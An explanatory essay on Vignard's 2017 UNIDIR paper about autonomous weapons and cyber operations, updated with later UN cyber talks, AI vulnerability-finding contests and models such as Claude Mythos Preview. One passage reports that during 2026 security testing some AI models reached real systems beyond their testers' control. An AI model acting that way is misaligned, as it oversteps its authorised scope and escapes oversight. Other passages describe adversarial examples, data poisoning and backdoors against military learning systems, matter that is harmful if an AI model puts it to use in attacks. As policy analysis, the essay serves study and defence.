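# The UNIDIR 2017 paper on autonomous weapon systems and cyber operations

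## What the paper is and the two UN discussions it compares

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies: Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations* is a sixteen-page paper by Vignard on how autonomy in physical weapons and autonomy in cyber operations relate to each other. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research institute within the UN, published it in late 2017 as UNIDIR Resources No. 7, the seventh in a series on the weaponization of such technologies.

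Kerstin Vignard drafted the paper, drawing on a meeting about cyber, artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy that UNIDIR convened in November 2015. Canada, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland provided dedicated funding. The paper is dated only 2017, but Vignard mentions that the United Arab Emirates created a minister for AI in October 2017, and describes the UN expert group on autonomous weapons as just starting its deliberations. These details place the paper shortly before or around the group's first meeting.

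Vignard objects that diplomats were treating autonomous weapons as physical objects, even though code makes them autonomous. The same kinds of software are used to attack and defend computer networks, and militaries want autonomy there for much the same reasons, including speed. Vignard also argues that the two fields affect each other. A cyber operation can be an effective way to stop an autonomous weapon, automated systems may set each other off in ways nobody planned, and attackers can break into anything that runs on software. States discussing autonomous weapons therefore have to decide whether their definitions cover cyber tools, and should consider cyber risks even if they exclude those tools. Vignard advises against merging the two sets of talks.

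### The terms

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. This wording follows a working definition that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed in 2015. In UN talks, these weapons are usually called lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The definition depends on what a system does, not how it is built, so a weapon that compares radar signals with a fixed list of targets could meet it. Vignard nonetheless expects that machine learning will be what distinguishes weapons with significant autonomy from merely automated ones. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings, using examples or trial and error, until its outputs are good enough, without programmers writing out the rules for each decision.

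Vignard uses "cyber operation" as a neutral term for offensive or defensive action through computer code. The field had no standard vocabulary in 2017, and Vignard preferred this term to "cyber weapon" or "cyber bomb". Offensive operations often rely on an exploit, which is software or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw in a computer system. If the system's makers and users do not know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day, and no fix exists when an attacker first uses it.

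In an autonomous cyber operation, software chooses its targets or actions without a person approving each one. For example, in a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, competing machines had to find and patch flaws in their own code within seconds while looking for weaknesses in their opponents' systems. Automated network defences already respond to threats too fast for anyone to supervise in real time, and Vignard leaves open the point at which such a response becomes autonomous.

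International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take precautions to spare civilians. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state party to check, before any attack, whether international law would prohibit the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". "Means or method of warfare" is broad enough to include things that few people would call weapons.

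### Two discussions with little contact

The talks on LAWS take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, including landmines and blinding lasers. A 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had helped campaigners draw more international attention to the subject. From 2014 the treaty's parties held a week of informal expert meetings each year. In late 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a UN working format, to consider a working definition and seek agreed recommendations. They also noted that the "risks posed by cyber operations in relation to LAWS" needed further thought. Those risks are the subject of Vignard's paper, although according to Vignard, technologies other than conventional weapons had played little part in the parties' discussions.

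These meetings centred on IHL. Delegates argued over whether LAWS could be lawful, who would answer for their use, and how states should carry out Article 36 reviews. They also debated "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep a real say over the use of force. Invited specialists and civil society groups took part.

The UN's cyber talks are older than its talks on autonomous weapons. Russia sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on information security in 1998, and the first cyber GGE met in 2004. Unlike the CCW's GGE, the cyber groups had only 15 to 25 member states and met in private. Companies, regional organisations, independent experts and other governments could not attend, even as observers. According to Vignard, neither meaningful human control nor Article 36 came up in the cyber groups' discussions. Campaigners were active on privacy and surveillance but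 had shown little interest in cyber operations as a matter of international security.

Vignard gives mostly institutional reasons why the two discussions hardly overlapped. Different officials followed them, usually from different sections of the same foreign ministry, and the groups met in different forums with different rules on access. Each group also tended to describe its own technology as if it were developing in isolation, so nobody had the job of asking how the two technologies might interact. Vignard gives no figures on who attended which meetings, but the formal arrangements fit this account, since one group answered to the parties to a treaty and the others to the General Assembly.

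### The record of the cyber talks

Five cyber GGEs had finished when Vignard wrote, and two of them had failed. A sixth followed, along with two open-ended working groups (OEWGs), which every UN member state can join.

| Body | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First GGE | 2004–2005 | No consensus |
| Second GGE | 2009–2010 | Report on threats, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Third GGE | 2012–2013 | Report: international law applies to states' use of information technology |
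| Fourth GGE | 2014–2015 | Report with voluntary norms and a list of legal principles |
| Fifth GGE | 2016–2017 | No consensus |
| First OEWG | 2019–2021 | Report by consensus of all member states |
| Sixth GGE | 2019–2021 | Report with more detail on international law |
| Second OEWG | 2021–2025 | Three annual reports, a final report and a plan for a permanent body |

Samuel (2025) attributes the first failure to disagreement among the permanent members of the Security Council and to limited international interest in the subject. Disagreement over law contributed to the failure in 2017. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, report that the fifth group could not agree on some aspects of how international law applies to states' use of information and communications technologies, the UN's term for the cyber field.

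The same history slightly qualifies Vignard's contrast between the two tracks, because the cyber experts had touched on the law of war before 2017. The 2015 GGE report noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, which are the core of IHL. In 2021 the sixth GGE went further and referred to IHL by name, adding that it applies only in armed conflict and that states needed to study how and when its principles apply. According to Vignard, the cyber experts had not addressed human control or the review of new weapons by 2017.

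After the 2017 failure, the process split. IDSA's *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run* traces the split to two 2018 General Assembly resolutions, a Russian-backed one that created the first OEWG and an American-backed one that created the sixth GGE. The GGE format ended in 2021, and the second OEWG continued alone under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN. That group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025.

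IHL proved much harder to discuss there than under the CCW. In *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) describe a continuing dispute over military use of cyber capabilities. Some states argued that stressing IHL would make cyber conflict look legitimate, while others replied that states could use such capabilities in war if they respected IHL. In the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states only repeated the sixth GGE's formula, including the need for further study.

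The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, sees the final text as a retreat. By its account, negotiators removed a reference to an ICRC resolution that many states had supported, and opponents blocked a proposed standing group on international law because they feared it would lead to a new cyber treaty. The Center also writes that the final version lost agreed language on the applicability of international law. That seems too strong, since states reaffirm at least twice in the adopted text that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies. The loss of the standing group probably matters more, because the permanent body now has no specialised forum for legal questions.

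That body is the Global Mechanism, a subsidiary of the General Assembly. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, chaired by Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN. It is designed to have a plenary each year, a review conference every five years and two thematic groups, which are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. It works by consensus, which gives every state a veto.

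### How open the cyber talks are now

The cyber talks are no longer closed to governments in the way Vignard described. Any member state can now take part, and the public can follow much of what is said. Outsiders can therefore study these talks in a detail that was impossible for the early GGEs. Dominioni and Persi Paoli, for example, counted 3,210 statements by states over the second OEWG's eleven sessions, working from more than 279 hours of recordings on the UN's web television service.

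Companies, researchers and campaigners have gained less. The Global Mechanism's rules, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, let a state object to an organisation's accreditation, although UNIDIR (2026) describes the mechanism as a "permanent, open and inclusive forum". The objecting state must inform the chair but need not give a reason. The chair can then consult for up to three months, and lifting the objection requires consensus. Accredited organisations may attend plenaries and speak in sessions set aside for them, and the chair may also let them speak after states if time permits. Other organisations can still submit written contributions.

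In the first round, states vetoed 50 of 92 applicants, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Many of those blocked had contributed to the earlier talks for years. The chair's consultations did not change the objectors' minds. At the July plenary, some states complained that this cut the talks off from expertise they needed. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, others answered that all states had agreed to the procedure and that it helped keep politics out of the discussion.

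The UN cyber discussions are still less open than the CCW meetings Vignard described in 2017, but the gap is much smaller. The thematic groups could narrow it further. According to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity dedicated thematic groups (DTGs) 2026*, the first group's remit provides for "technical experts and other stakeholders" to take part. States disagree about what that means in practice. Some expect outsiders to be present throughout, while others regard expert briefings as an option.

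### AI on the cyber agenda

AI now comes up regularly in the cyber talks. Dominioni and Persi Paoli date the change to the sessions after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when states began to discuss how language models might help criminals and spread misinformation. China, Russia and Nicaragua, speaking for a group of states, objected that the working group was taking up topics that belonged to other UN processes.

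AI still appeared in the text as one threat among many. In the 2025 final report, states noted that AI creates both vulnerabilities and security solutions, that language models have made malicious activity easier, and that AI systems and their training data need protection. By July 2026 the tone was more urgent. Delegations at the plenary described AI as a force multiplier that automates the search for vulnerabilities and speeds up attacks. One of the two thematic groups covers emerging threats and technological change. Some delegations again asked the Global Mechanism not to duplicate UN work on AI governance. The two processes have at least a personal link, since López also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva that month. EU Cyber Direct welcomes the overlap but thinks the two conversations will proceed separately without deliberate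 effort to connect them.

Autonomy itself has received much less attention. At the working group's March 2023 session, El Salvador, Germany, Czechia, Japan and France were among the states that raised autonomous decision-making as a new kind of threat. Two years later, the final report's section on threats covers AI-generated malware and deepfakes but does not mention autonomous cyber operations or human control over them.

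## What autonomous weapons and autonomous cyber operations have in common

Vignard finds that both fields depend on learning algorithms, are dominated by private companies, interest malicious actors, fit poorly with arms control, and are difficult to test and verify. The comparison depends on which cyber tools count as autonomous, but Vignard does not settle where automation ends and autonomy begins.

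### Automated and autonomous cyber operations

One of Vignard's examples is automatic exploit generation, in which software searches a program for bugs and produces working exploits for them. DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge combined this with defence. Each machine had to choose which flaws to patch, which opponents to attack and how to divide its limited resources, and the contest moved too fast for humans to help. Mayhem, the winner, later earned its developers a US Defense Department contract to look for flaws in operating systems and in the military's custom programs.

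The evidence for MonsterMind, another of Vignard's examples, is much weaker. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), alleged that an NSA programme of that name was on its way to becoming autonomous. He said it might strike back instantly at the source of an attack, and that an error could start a war. Snowden is Vignard's only source for this, so the example is better evidence of people's fears than of what the NSA had built.

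Vignard expects machine learning to distinguish autonomous weapons from automated ones. This is a poor test for cyber tools, even for Vignard's own examples. Programmers could write a fixed rule that makes a defensive system strike back at any computer sending it malware. The system would select its targets without anyone's approval, even though it used no machine learning.

Tim McFarland, a researcher at the University of Queensland, gives a better account in Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), a volume from NATO's cyber defence centre. He defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can do its task without an operator, whatever technology it uses. Even a thermostat has a trace of autonomy. A typical firewall, which admits or blocks network traffic according to fixed rules, has little, while a system that also spots suspicious activity,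 changes the firewall's settings and repairs damage has more. People tend to call a system autonomous once they can no longer foresee each step it will take. Machine learning helps designers build such systems because it suits situations they cannot describe in advance, but they can also build them in other ways. The Cyber Grand Challenge machines, for example, combined various tools with expert knowledge, and their designers had to encode the necessary reasoning beforehand.

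A system can learn without being autonomous. Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist writing in the same volume, notes that machine-learning systems are very hard to predict but typically do not govern themselves. A spam filter, for example, can learn from millions of messages and still only sort mail. The legal definition in Margulies's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (2020) also omits machine learning and depends only on whether software selects particular actions without specific human approval beforehand. Everyday usage is inconsistent. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes the entries in a later contest, whose rules barred human involvement, as "autonomous", whereas Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, calls the same kind of system "fully automated".

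McFarland also argues that autonomy is a form of human control, which people exercise in advance through programming. This usefully corrects talk of machines with a will of their own, but it fits recent systems less well. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, while companies were testing their models' security skills, some models made by OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic got as far as real systems. McFarland makes an exception for malfunctions, but a model that does this may simply be pursuing the goal its testers set, even though they did not control how far it would go. For legal purposes, it therefore seems more useful to ask what people decided beforehand, and how well they could foresee the result, than whether a system is autonomous.

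### Dependence on learning algorithms

According to a researcher whom Vignard quotes, robots and purely digital agents differ mainly in where they act, because software is central to both. More autonomy requires more capable software, and by 2017 machine learning was producing the most striking progress. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat a human champion at the board game Go in 2016 after analysing human matches. About eighteen months later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself the game by trial and error and outperformed AlphaGo within days.

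The Go example shows how fast learning systems were improving, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Vignard concedes that success in games may not carry over to settings where adversaries look for weaknesses.

A harder test, in software security, came in August 2025 with the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code, based on real open-source software, for flaws that the organisers had planted. DARPA reports that together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semi-final a year earlier, systems had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists' systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

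Language models produced these results together with older techniques. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, of which only $82,000 went on language models. All 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs, although the systems had also found six real flaws in C programs.

General-purpose models have taken automatic exploit generation further. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model autonomously found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

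The size of the advance depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations with access to the model, publicly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. The maintainers of curl, a code library that experts and AI tools had already checked heavily, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms.

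The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The journalist Tom Quinn notes that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, but that caveat is becoming outdated. By 1 December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved the institute's hardest simulated network, in which the testers had planted no flaw.

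Autonomous weapons and autonomous cyber operations always depend on software, but only some of that software uses machine learning. Machine learning has become central to advanced cyber operations, much as Vignard expected, but autonomous weapons depend on it less consistently. For example, warships have carried Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, since 1980, long before modern machine learning.

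### Private companies

In both fields, according to Vignard, private companies employ the experts, do most of the research and own much of the infrastructure. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that large technology companies spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016. Civilian industry used to adapt military technology, but armed forces now increasingly adapt civilian technology. Companies had also begun to propose rules for states. Microsoft suggested norms for behaviour in cyberspace in 2016 and a "Digital Geneva Convention" in 2017. Yet the private sector had no formal role in the international talks on either subject.

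In the cyber field, the companies' position has since become stronger. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes as limiting the model to a few major technology companies. A private company was deciding who could use one of the most capable tools for both attack and defence. Even DARPA's contest relied on private companies, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donating $350,000 worth of model access for the final.

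Vignard's claim applies less well to offensive tools made by states. A government agency developed EternalBlue, the exploit used in one of the worst cyber incidents of 2017. Governments also have more influence over physical weapons, whoever writes the software, because they are the main buyers and can license exports.

### Malicious actors

Vignard's evidence on malicious actors shows both a similarity and a difference between autonomous weapons and cyber operations. People usually described sophisticated autonomous weapons as too advanced for criminals and armed groups, although some worried about crude versions made from commercial parts. In cyber operations, criminals and other attackers were already active, and a growing market for exploits gave them a reason to find and sell new ones.

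AI took some time to change this visibly. In late September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The attackers combined software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of these tools.

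The NCSC's findings support Vignard's point that malicious actors can easily obtain such tools. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses involved were new, and a typical attacker gained no new capability. The tools were still easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

Autonomous weapons would spread more slowly than autonomous cyber capabilities. A criminal can rent a model from anywhere, but each attack with an autonomous weapon requires a vehicle, a payload and a way to get them near the target. Commercial drones make these requirements easier to meet.

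### The poor fit of arms control

Arms control has traditionally limited the number of weapons or restricted access to sensitive materials and equipment. Vignard doubts that this could work for software, which anyone can copy almost instantly and send anywhere at minimal cost. A list of forbidden programs would be out of date before negotiators agreed on it. They could not list a zero-day, because only a small circle would know it existed. Some governments also feared that regulating such widely useful technology would cut them off from it or hold back civilian research.

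An exploit loses its value only as people install the fix, so Vignard goes too far in adding that a zero-day is "worthless once announced, discovered or used". A hacking group called the Shadow Brokers stole and published the EternalBlue exploit, and other attackers combined it with WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals, among many other victims. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The NCSC likewise found in 2026 that attackers were succeeding with familiar weaknesses. This makes Vignard's warning about governments that stockpile exploits more serious, since a stolen exploit can do great damage even after the flaw is public.

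Negotiators can avoid an outdated list by regulating a whole category of software, but then they risk restricting defenders too. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, added controls on systems for producing, operating or delivering intrusion software. According to Vignard, these hampered legitimate research on countering surveillance and on finding software flaws. In December 2017, around the time Vignard's paper appeared, the members exempted technical exchanges for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents. This addressed part of the researchers' complaint, so Vignard's description of the attempt as unsuccessful now needs some qualification. However, software is still easy to copy, and export rules do not stop people who are willing to break them.

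AI models have created a point of control that Vignard did not consider. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, outsiders cannot copy it without stealing it. Anthropic could therefore restrict Mythos Preview in a way that no government can restrict a leaked exploit. Such a restriction delays attackers only until similar abilities appear elsewhere, and the attackers the NCSC described were already using open models that anyone can download. Governments may also want to spread these tools. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists in its 2025 contest to publish their systems as open-source software so that defenders could use them.

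### Testing and verification

An Article 36 review depends on reviewers being able to examine a weapon before anyone uses it. Vignard points out that some systems continue to learn after deployment, so the version in use may no longer be the one the reviewers approved. Armed forces could avoid this by stopping the learning before deployment, but some proposed systems would need to keep learning. Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, describe a NATO research group's design for software agents that would run inside military systems and fight malware, often out of contact with people. These agents would have to learn during use because enemy malware would keep changing.

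The research group did not expect such agents to be available for daily military use for at least 10 to 15 years. Certification and large-scale simulation were among the unsolved problems. The estimate still looks reasonable. In autumn 2026 David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, judged that ideas for autonomous AI defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

In Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, the weapons-review specialists Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland argue that legal reviewers can assess an autonomous cyber tool if they can predict or limit its effects, even if they cannot say exactly how it will produce them. Reviewers of an ordinary weapon presume that soldiers will use it lawfully. When software makes part of the targeting decision, they must also test whether the software can apply the law, for example by distinguishing a military system from a civilian one. If the code can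 change itself, a later version may count as a new weapon and need another review.

This approach suits physical weapons better than cyber tools. A manufacturer can fire many copies of the same missile and record the results, but states usually build a cyber tool for one operation, and it is unlikely to send back useful data on how it performed. *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by (Autonomous) Cyber Capabilities* (2021), a chapter in *International Law and Weapons Review*, notes that some cyber tools may also escape review altogether because their effects do not amount to an "attack" in the conventional sense, even if they do more harm than traditional weapons.

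Neural networks make any review harder. They pass data through layers of connected nodes, and Vignard writes that this process is too complex for anyone to trace an output back to its reasons. He concludes that there was "no way at present" to test, verify and validate that such a system would perform as requested. This reasoning conflates explaining a system's outputs with testing its performance. Engineers can measure how often a system fails over thousands of trials without knowing why it fails, but they cannot guarantee its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Margulies warns that autonomous software can be "brittle", meaning that changed details in the input may produce arbitrary changes in the output. In war, an enemy would look for inputs that cause such changes.

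Opacity also matters less when people can check the result. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Developers can likewise test a patch before they install it. People have no similar way to check an autonomous weapon's choice of target, or an autonomous attack on a live network, before the harm occurs. In both fields, the important difference is whether a use leaves time for checking.

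Checking whether other states are keeping to an agreement is a separate problem. Vignard doubts that states or companies would open their code to inspectors, and thinks it might be nearly impossible to tell whether code is military. Owners do sometimes open their code, as DARPA did when it published the finalists' systems. But access would not be enough, because the same software can find a flaw for a maintainer to fix or for an attacker to exploit, and reading the code would not tell an inspector which use its owner intended.

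Vignard briefly suggests that distributed ledgers such as blockchain might help. These are records that many parties hold copies of, which makes them hard to alter unnoticed. States could use one to record which version of a program they had declared or reviewed. The ledger would not show what the program does, whether a weapon is running that version, or whether someone has kept an undeclared copy.

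Inspectors can count physical weapons, but nobody can count the copies of a program, and Vignard is right that this undermines one of the oldest methods of verification. Even so, a count of drones or missiles would not show how autonomous they are, because a software update could allow an operator-controlled drone to select its own targets.

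## How cyber operations and autonomous weapons affect each other

Vignard describes three ways in which cyber operations and autonomous weapons affect each other. They can drive an arms race, they can trigger each other by accident, and cyber operations can subvert the weapons. For example, an enemy could attack the software that lets a drone select its own targets.

### Measure and countermeasure

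When a state deploys autonomous weapons, its opponents look for ways to stop them. Cyber operations are attractive because an exploit can sit unnoticed in a weapon's software until an attacker triggers it, without the warning that an incoming missile gives. The state responds by hardening its weapons, reducing the functions an attacker could reach, and its opponents develop better exploits. Vignard expects this cycle to continue because every system has exploitable flaws, and fears it could be destabilising because no agreed norms or rules would slow it.

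The incentive to attack is plausible, especially for a weaker state. In the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 27*, a hypothetical case for lawyers, a country with an advanced, networked arsenal faces one that lacks such weapons but has a trained cyber team looking for flaws in them. However, jamming a drone, deceiving it with decoys or shooting it down requires no access to its code, whereas an exploit requires good intelligence about the software and a way to reach it. The extra work is worthwhile mainly when one exploit could disable a whole fleet. Vignard gives no example of a state that developed cyber tools because a rival had autonomous weapons.

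Hardening affects some attackers more than others. *The weaponization of artificial intelligence* cites a US Defense Science Board task force that divided attackers into those who use off-the-shelf tools, those who can discover new flaws, and those who can spend billions creating flaws where none existed. Good hardening should stop most of the first group and leave mainly rich states able to attack. Those states may also bypass the hardened software, for example through a supplier. Vignard's claim that hardening will "inevitably" produce more sophisticated attacks is therefore too strong.

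The claim about norms also needs qualifying, because by Vignard's own account the UN's cyber groups had already recommended several norms of responsible behaviour. Those norms were voluntary, however, and states seem unlikely to agree not to hack each other's weapons in wartime. An enemy's weapon is normally a lawful target, and disabling it with code may hurt fewer people than bombing it. Such hacking is more dangerous in peacetime, when a government that discovers a rival's exploit in its arsenal may conclude that an attack is coming, or stop trusting weapons it relies on for deterrence.

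### Flash events

Two automated systems can also cause trouble when both work as intended. In a stock market "flash crash", trading algorithms react to one another and prices collapse before anyone can step in. Vignard quotes a 2013 study of such crashes by Neil Johnson and colleagues, who argued that new kinds of behaviour appear once systems act too fast for people to intervene.

Vignard's other example is a book about flies, Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*. The biologist Michael Eisen described looking for a copy of the out-of-print book in an April 2011 blog post, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

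Dividing the higher price by the lower gives 1.270589, the multiplier that bordeebook's software applied to profnath's price. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath's software then set its own price at 99.83% of bordeebook's. Each rule made sense by itself. Profnath was slightly undercutting a competitor, and bordeebook may have planned to buy the other copy if anyone ordered from it, which would explain the markup. Together, the rules multiplied the price in every cycle by:

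0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The price therefore rose by almost 27% each time both sellers updated. At that rate, growing about 592,000-fold, from $40 to $23,698,655.93, would take about 56 cycles (log 592,000 / log 1.2684). The model also fits the prices that people saw, since exactly ten cycles take bordeebook's $2,198,177.95 to the peak.

The prices peaked on 18 April, when profnath noticed and lowered its own. Neatorama's *A $23 Million Book About Flies* (2011) reports that the prices rose daily. At one cycle a day, 56 cycles take eight weeks, so people had plenty of time to intervene, but nobody was watching. The example is better evidence that unattended systems are dangerous than that fast ones are.

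A "flash conflict" would be a similar escalation between competing military AI systems, either in weapons or in the computers that support them. As in the book example, if each side's rule is to respond somewhat more strongly than it was provoked, the exchange grows even when neither system malfunctions. Military rivals also keep their rules secret, so they cannot test beforehand how their systems will interact.

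The example differs from armed conflict in other ways. A price can rise indefinitely, but missiles run out and take time to arrive, and commanders can withhold authority to fire. But nobody can reverse a lethal strike, while a seller can correct a price by hand and an exchange can cancel trades.

The physical limits give least protection in cyber operations, where software can repeat an action with almost no effort. Two automated network defences that strike back at each other would behave much like the booksellers' loop. Their exchange would turn into a shooting war only if someone had also allowed a cyber alarm to trigger physical weapons, or if commanders misunderstood what was happening and acted on it. Requiring a person's decision at that point would prevent this escalation, provided the person has time to think. Simple limits would also help. A $200 price cap would have stopped the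 booksellers' loop after seven cycles.

Vignard suggests that a cyber operation might also be designed to start a flash event, and a third country might gain from setting two rivals' systems against each other. This is realistic, but all of Vignard's evidence comes from commerce, so it cannot show how likely a flash conflict is.

### Shared code and diverse code

Flash events can happen within one country's forces as well. Different suppliers build different systems, each with algorithms optimised for its own task, and the systems may behave unexpectedly when they interact. Testing every combination is slow and expensive. Ten systems form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, not counting groups of three or more.

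Using the same code everywhere would make the systems easier to test and combine, but every weapon would share any flaw in it. Vignard concludes that armed forces must balance these benefits against this risk. If a fleet were split evenly among five independent programs, one exploit should work on only a fifth of the weapons, although an attacker would also have five programs to search for flaws.

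That calculation assumes that the programs are independent. Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, went undiscovered in many of the world's computer systems for nearly two and a half years. Products from rival companies had the flaw because they used the same code. A military that buys from five suppliers may likewise get less diversity than it expects. A sensible compromise is to standardise the messages that systems exchange while varying the software behind them, but this would not prevent two correctly connected systems from provoking each other.

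### Which weaknesses are special to autonomy

Autonomous weapons share many weaknesses with other modern weapons. Software has flaws, and a flaw in one missile is usually present in every missile of its class. Armed forces also buy commercial parts not designed to military security standards and try to secure them later. A supplier can leave a mistake in a component, or someone can insert a backdoor. According to Vignard, autonomy makes these problems worse because operators are further from the weapon and may take longer to notice that something is wrong.

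Vignard calls other weaknesses unique to autonomous weapons or particularly acute in them, and some of these arise because the weapons operate alone. If a weapon is out of contact, its operators cannot easily tell whether an attacker has compromised it. The longer it stays deployed, the more time an attacker has to find a flaw. In 2016 DARPA cited an estimate that such flaws last ten months on average before someone finds and patches them. AI tools can now find many flaws much faster, but this may not help a weapon that cannot receive updates. Once the makers publish a fix, attackers can study it to learn about the flaw while the deployed weapon still runs the old software.

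Like autonomous weapons, naval mines and submarines can operate for long periods without contact, in a mine's case for months. But a mine has little software to attack, and a submarine has a crew who may notice a fault. An autonomous weapon on a long mission could have complex software and nobody aboard.

Operators of machine-learning systems often cannot tell why a neural network produced a particular output, so they may not recognise one that an attacker has caused. The network may also surprise them when nothing is wrong. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that experts called "non-human". This kind of creativity is one reason to use AI, but Vignard points out that operators who get used to surprises can no longer rely on them as a sign that something has gone wrong.

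As a hypothetical example, suppose that a compromised weapon does something surprising on 90% of its missions. If a healthy weapon does so on 1%, a surprise is 90 times as likely from a compromised weapon as from a healthy one, and the operator should probably intervene. If healthy weapons surprise their operators on 30% of missions, a surprise is only three times as likely from a compromised weapon, so it is a much weaker reason to abort.

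Making a weapon more predictable can also make it easier to trick. Paul Scharre, in a 2016 report that Vignard quotes, describes "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy learns how a system usually reacts and exploits this. The ideal weapon would be predictable to its operators but not to the enemy, which is difficult to achieve if the enemy can watch it in action.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly to people, so that a learning system misclassifies it. In the standard illustration, a self-driving car's neural network assigns a score to each possible type of traffic sign, and normally gives "stop" the highest score when the car approaches a stop sign. An attacker looks for a small change to the image that lowers this score and raises the one for "speed limit". Because the network depends on patterns that people may not notice, the altered sign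 can still look like a stop sign to a human driver while the car drives through the junction without stopping.

On a battlefield, an enemy might use the same method to make a tank look harmless to a weapon or, much worse, to make something civilian look like a target. Hiding the tank is probably easier, because causing any mistake is generally easier than causing a particular one. The change must also work at different distances and angles and in different weather, and the attacker may have to guess how the weapon's classifier works.

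Vignard treats this as perhaps the most important interaction between cyber operations and autonomous weapons. But painting a pattern on a vehicle is closer to camouflage than to a cyber operation, because it does not involve breaking into a computer. Ordinary network security would not stop it. Other attacks of this kind, such as tampering with a system's training examples or corrupting the data it receives in use, do require access to the system.

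Vignard acknowledges that these machine-learning weaknesses affect "autonomy at rest", meaning software that advises people, as well as autonomous weapons, and mentions Project Maven, a US programme that uses AI to pick out objects in military imagery. Conversely, a weapon that follows fixed rules can be autonomous without a neural network, although decoys may still fool it.

Autonomy removes the person who might catch the error before the weapon fires. This matters, but how much depends on how carefully people would otherwise check the machine's advice. An analyst who approves hundreds of suggested targets in a day may catch very little.

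### Jamming and the case for autonomy

Autonomy can also make a weapon more secure. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, and an enemy who jams the link can make the drone useless. An autonomous drone can continue its mission without the link. Some people therefore argue that autonomous weapons would make an arsenal more resilient. Vignard mentions this view only in a footnote, but it deserves more attention, because hackers also have one less way to break into a weapon that receives no messages in flight.

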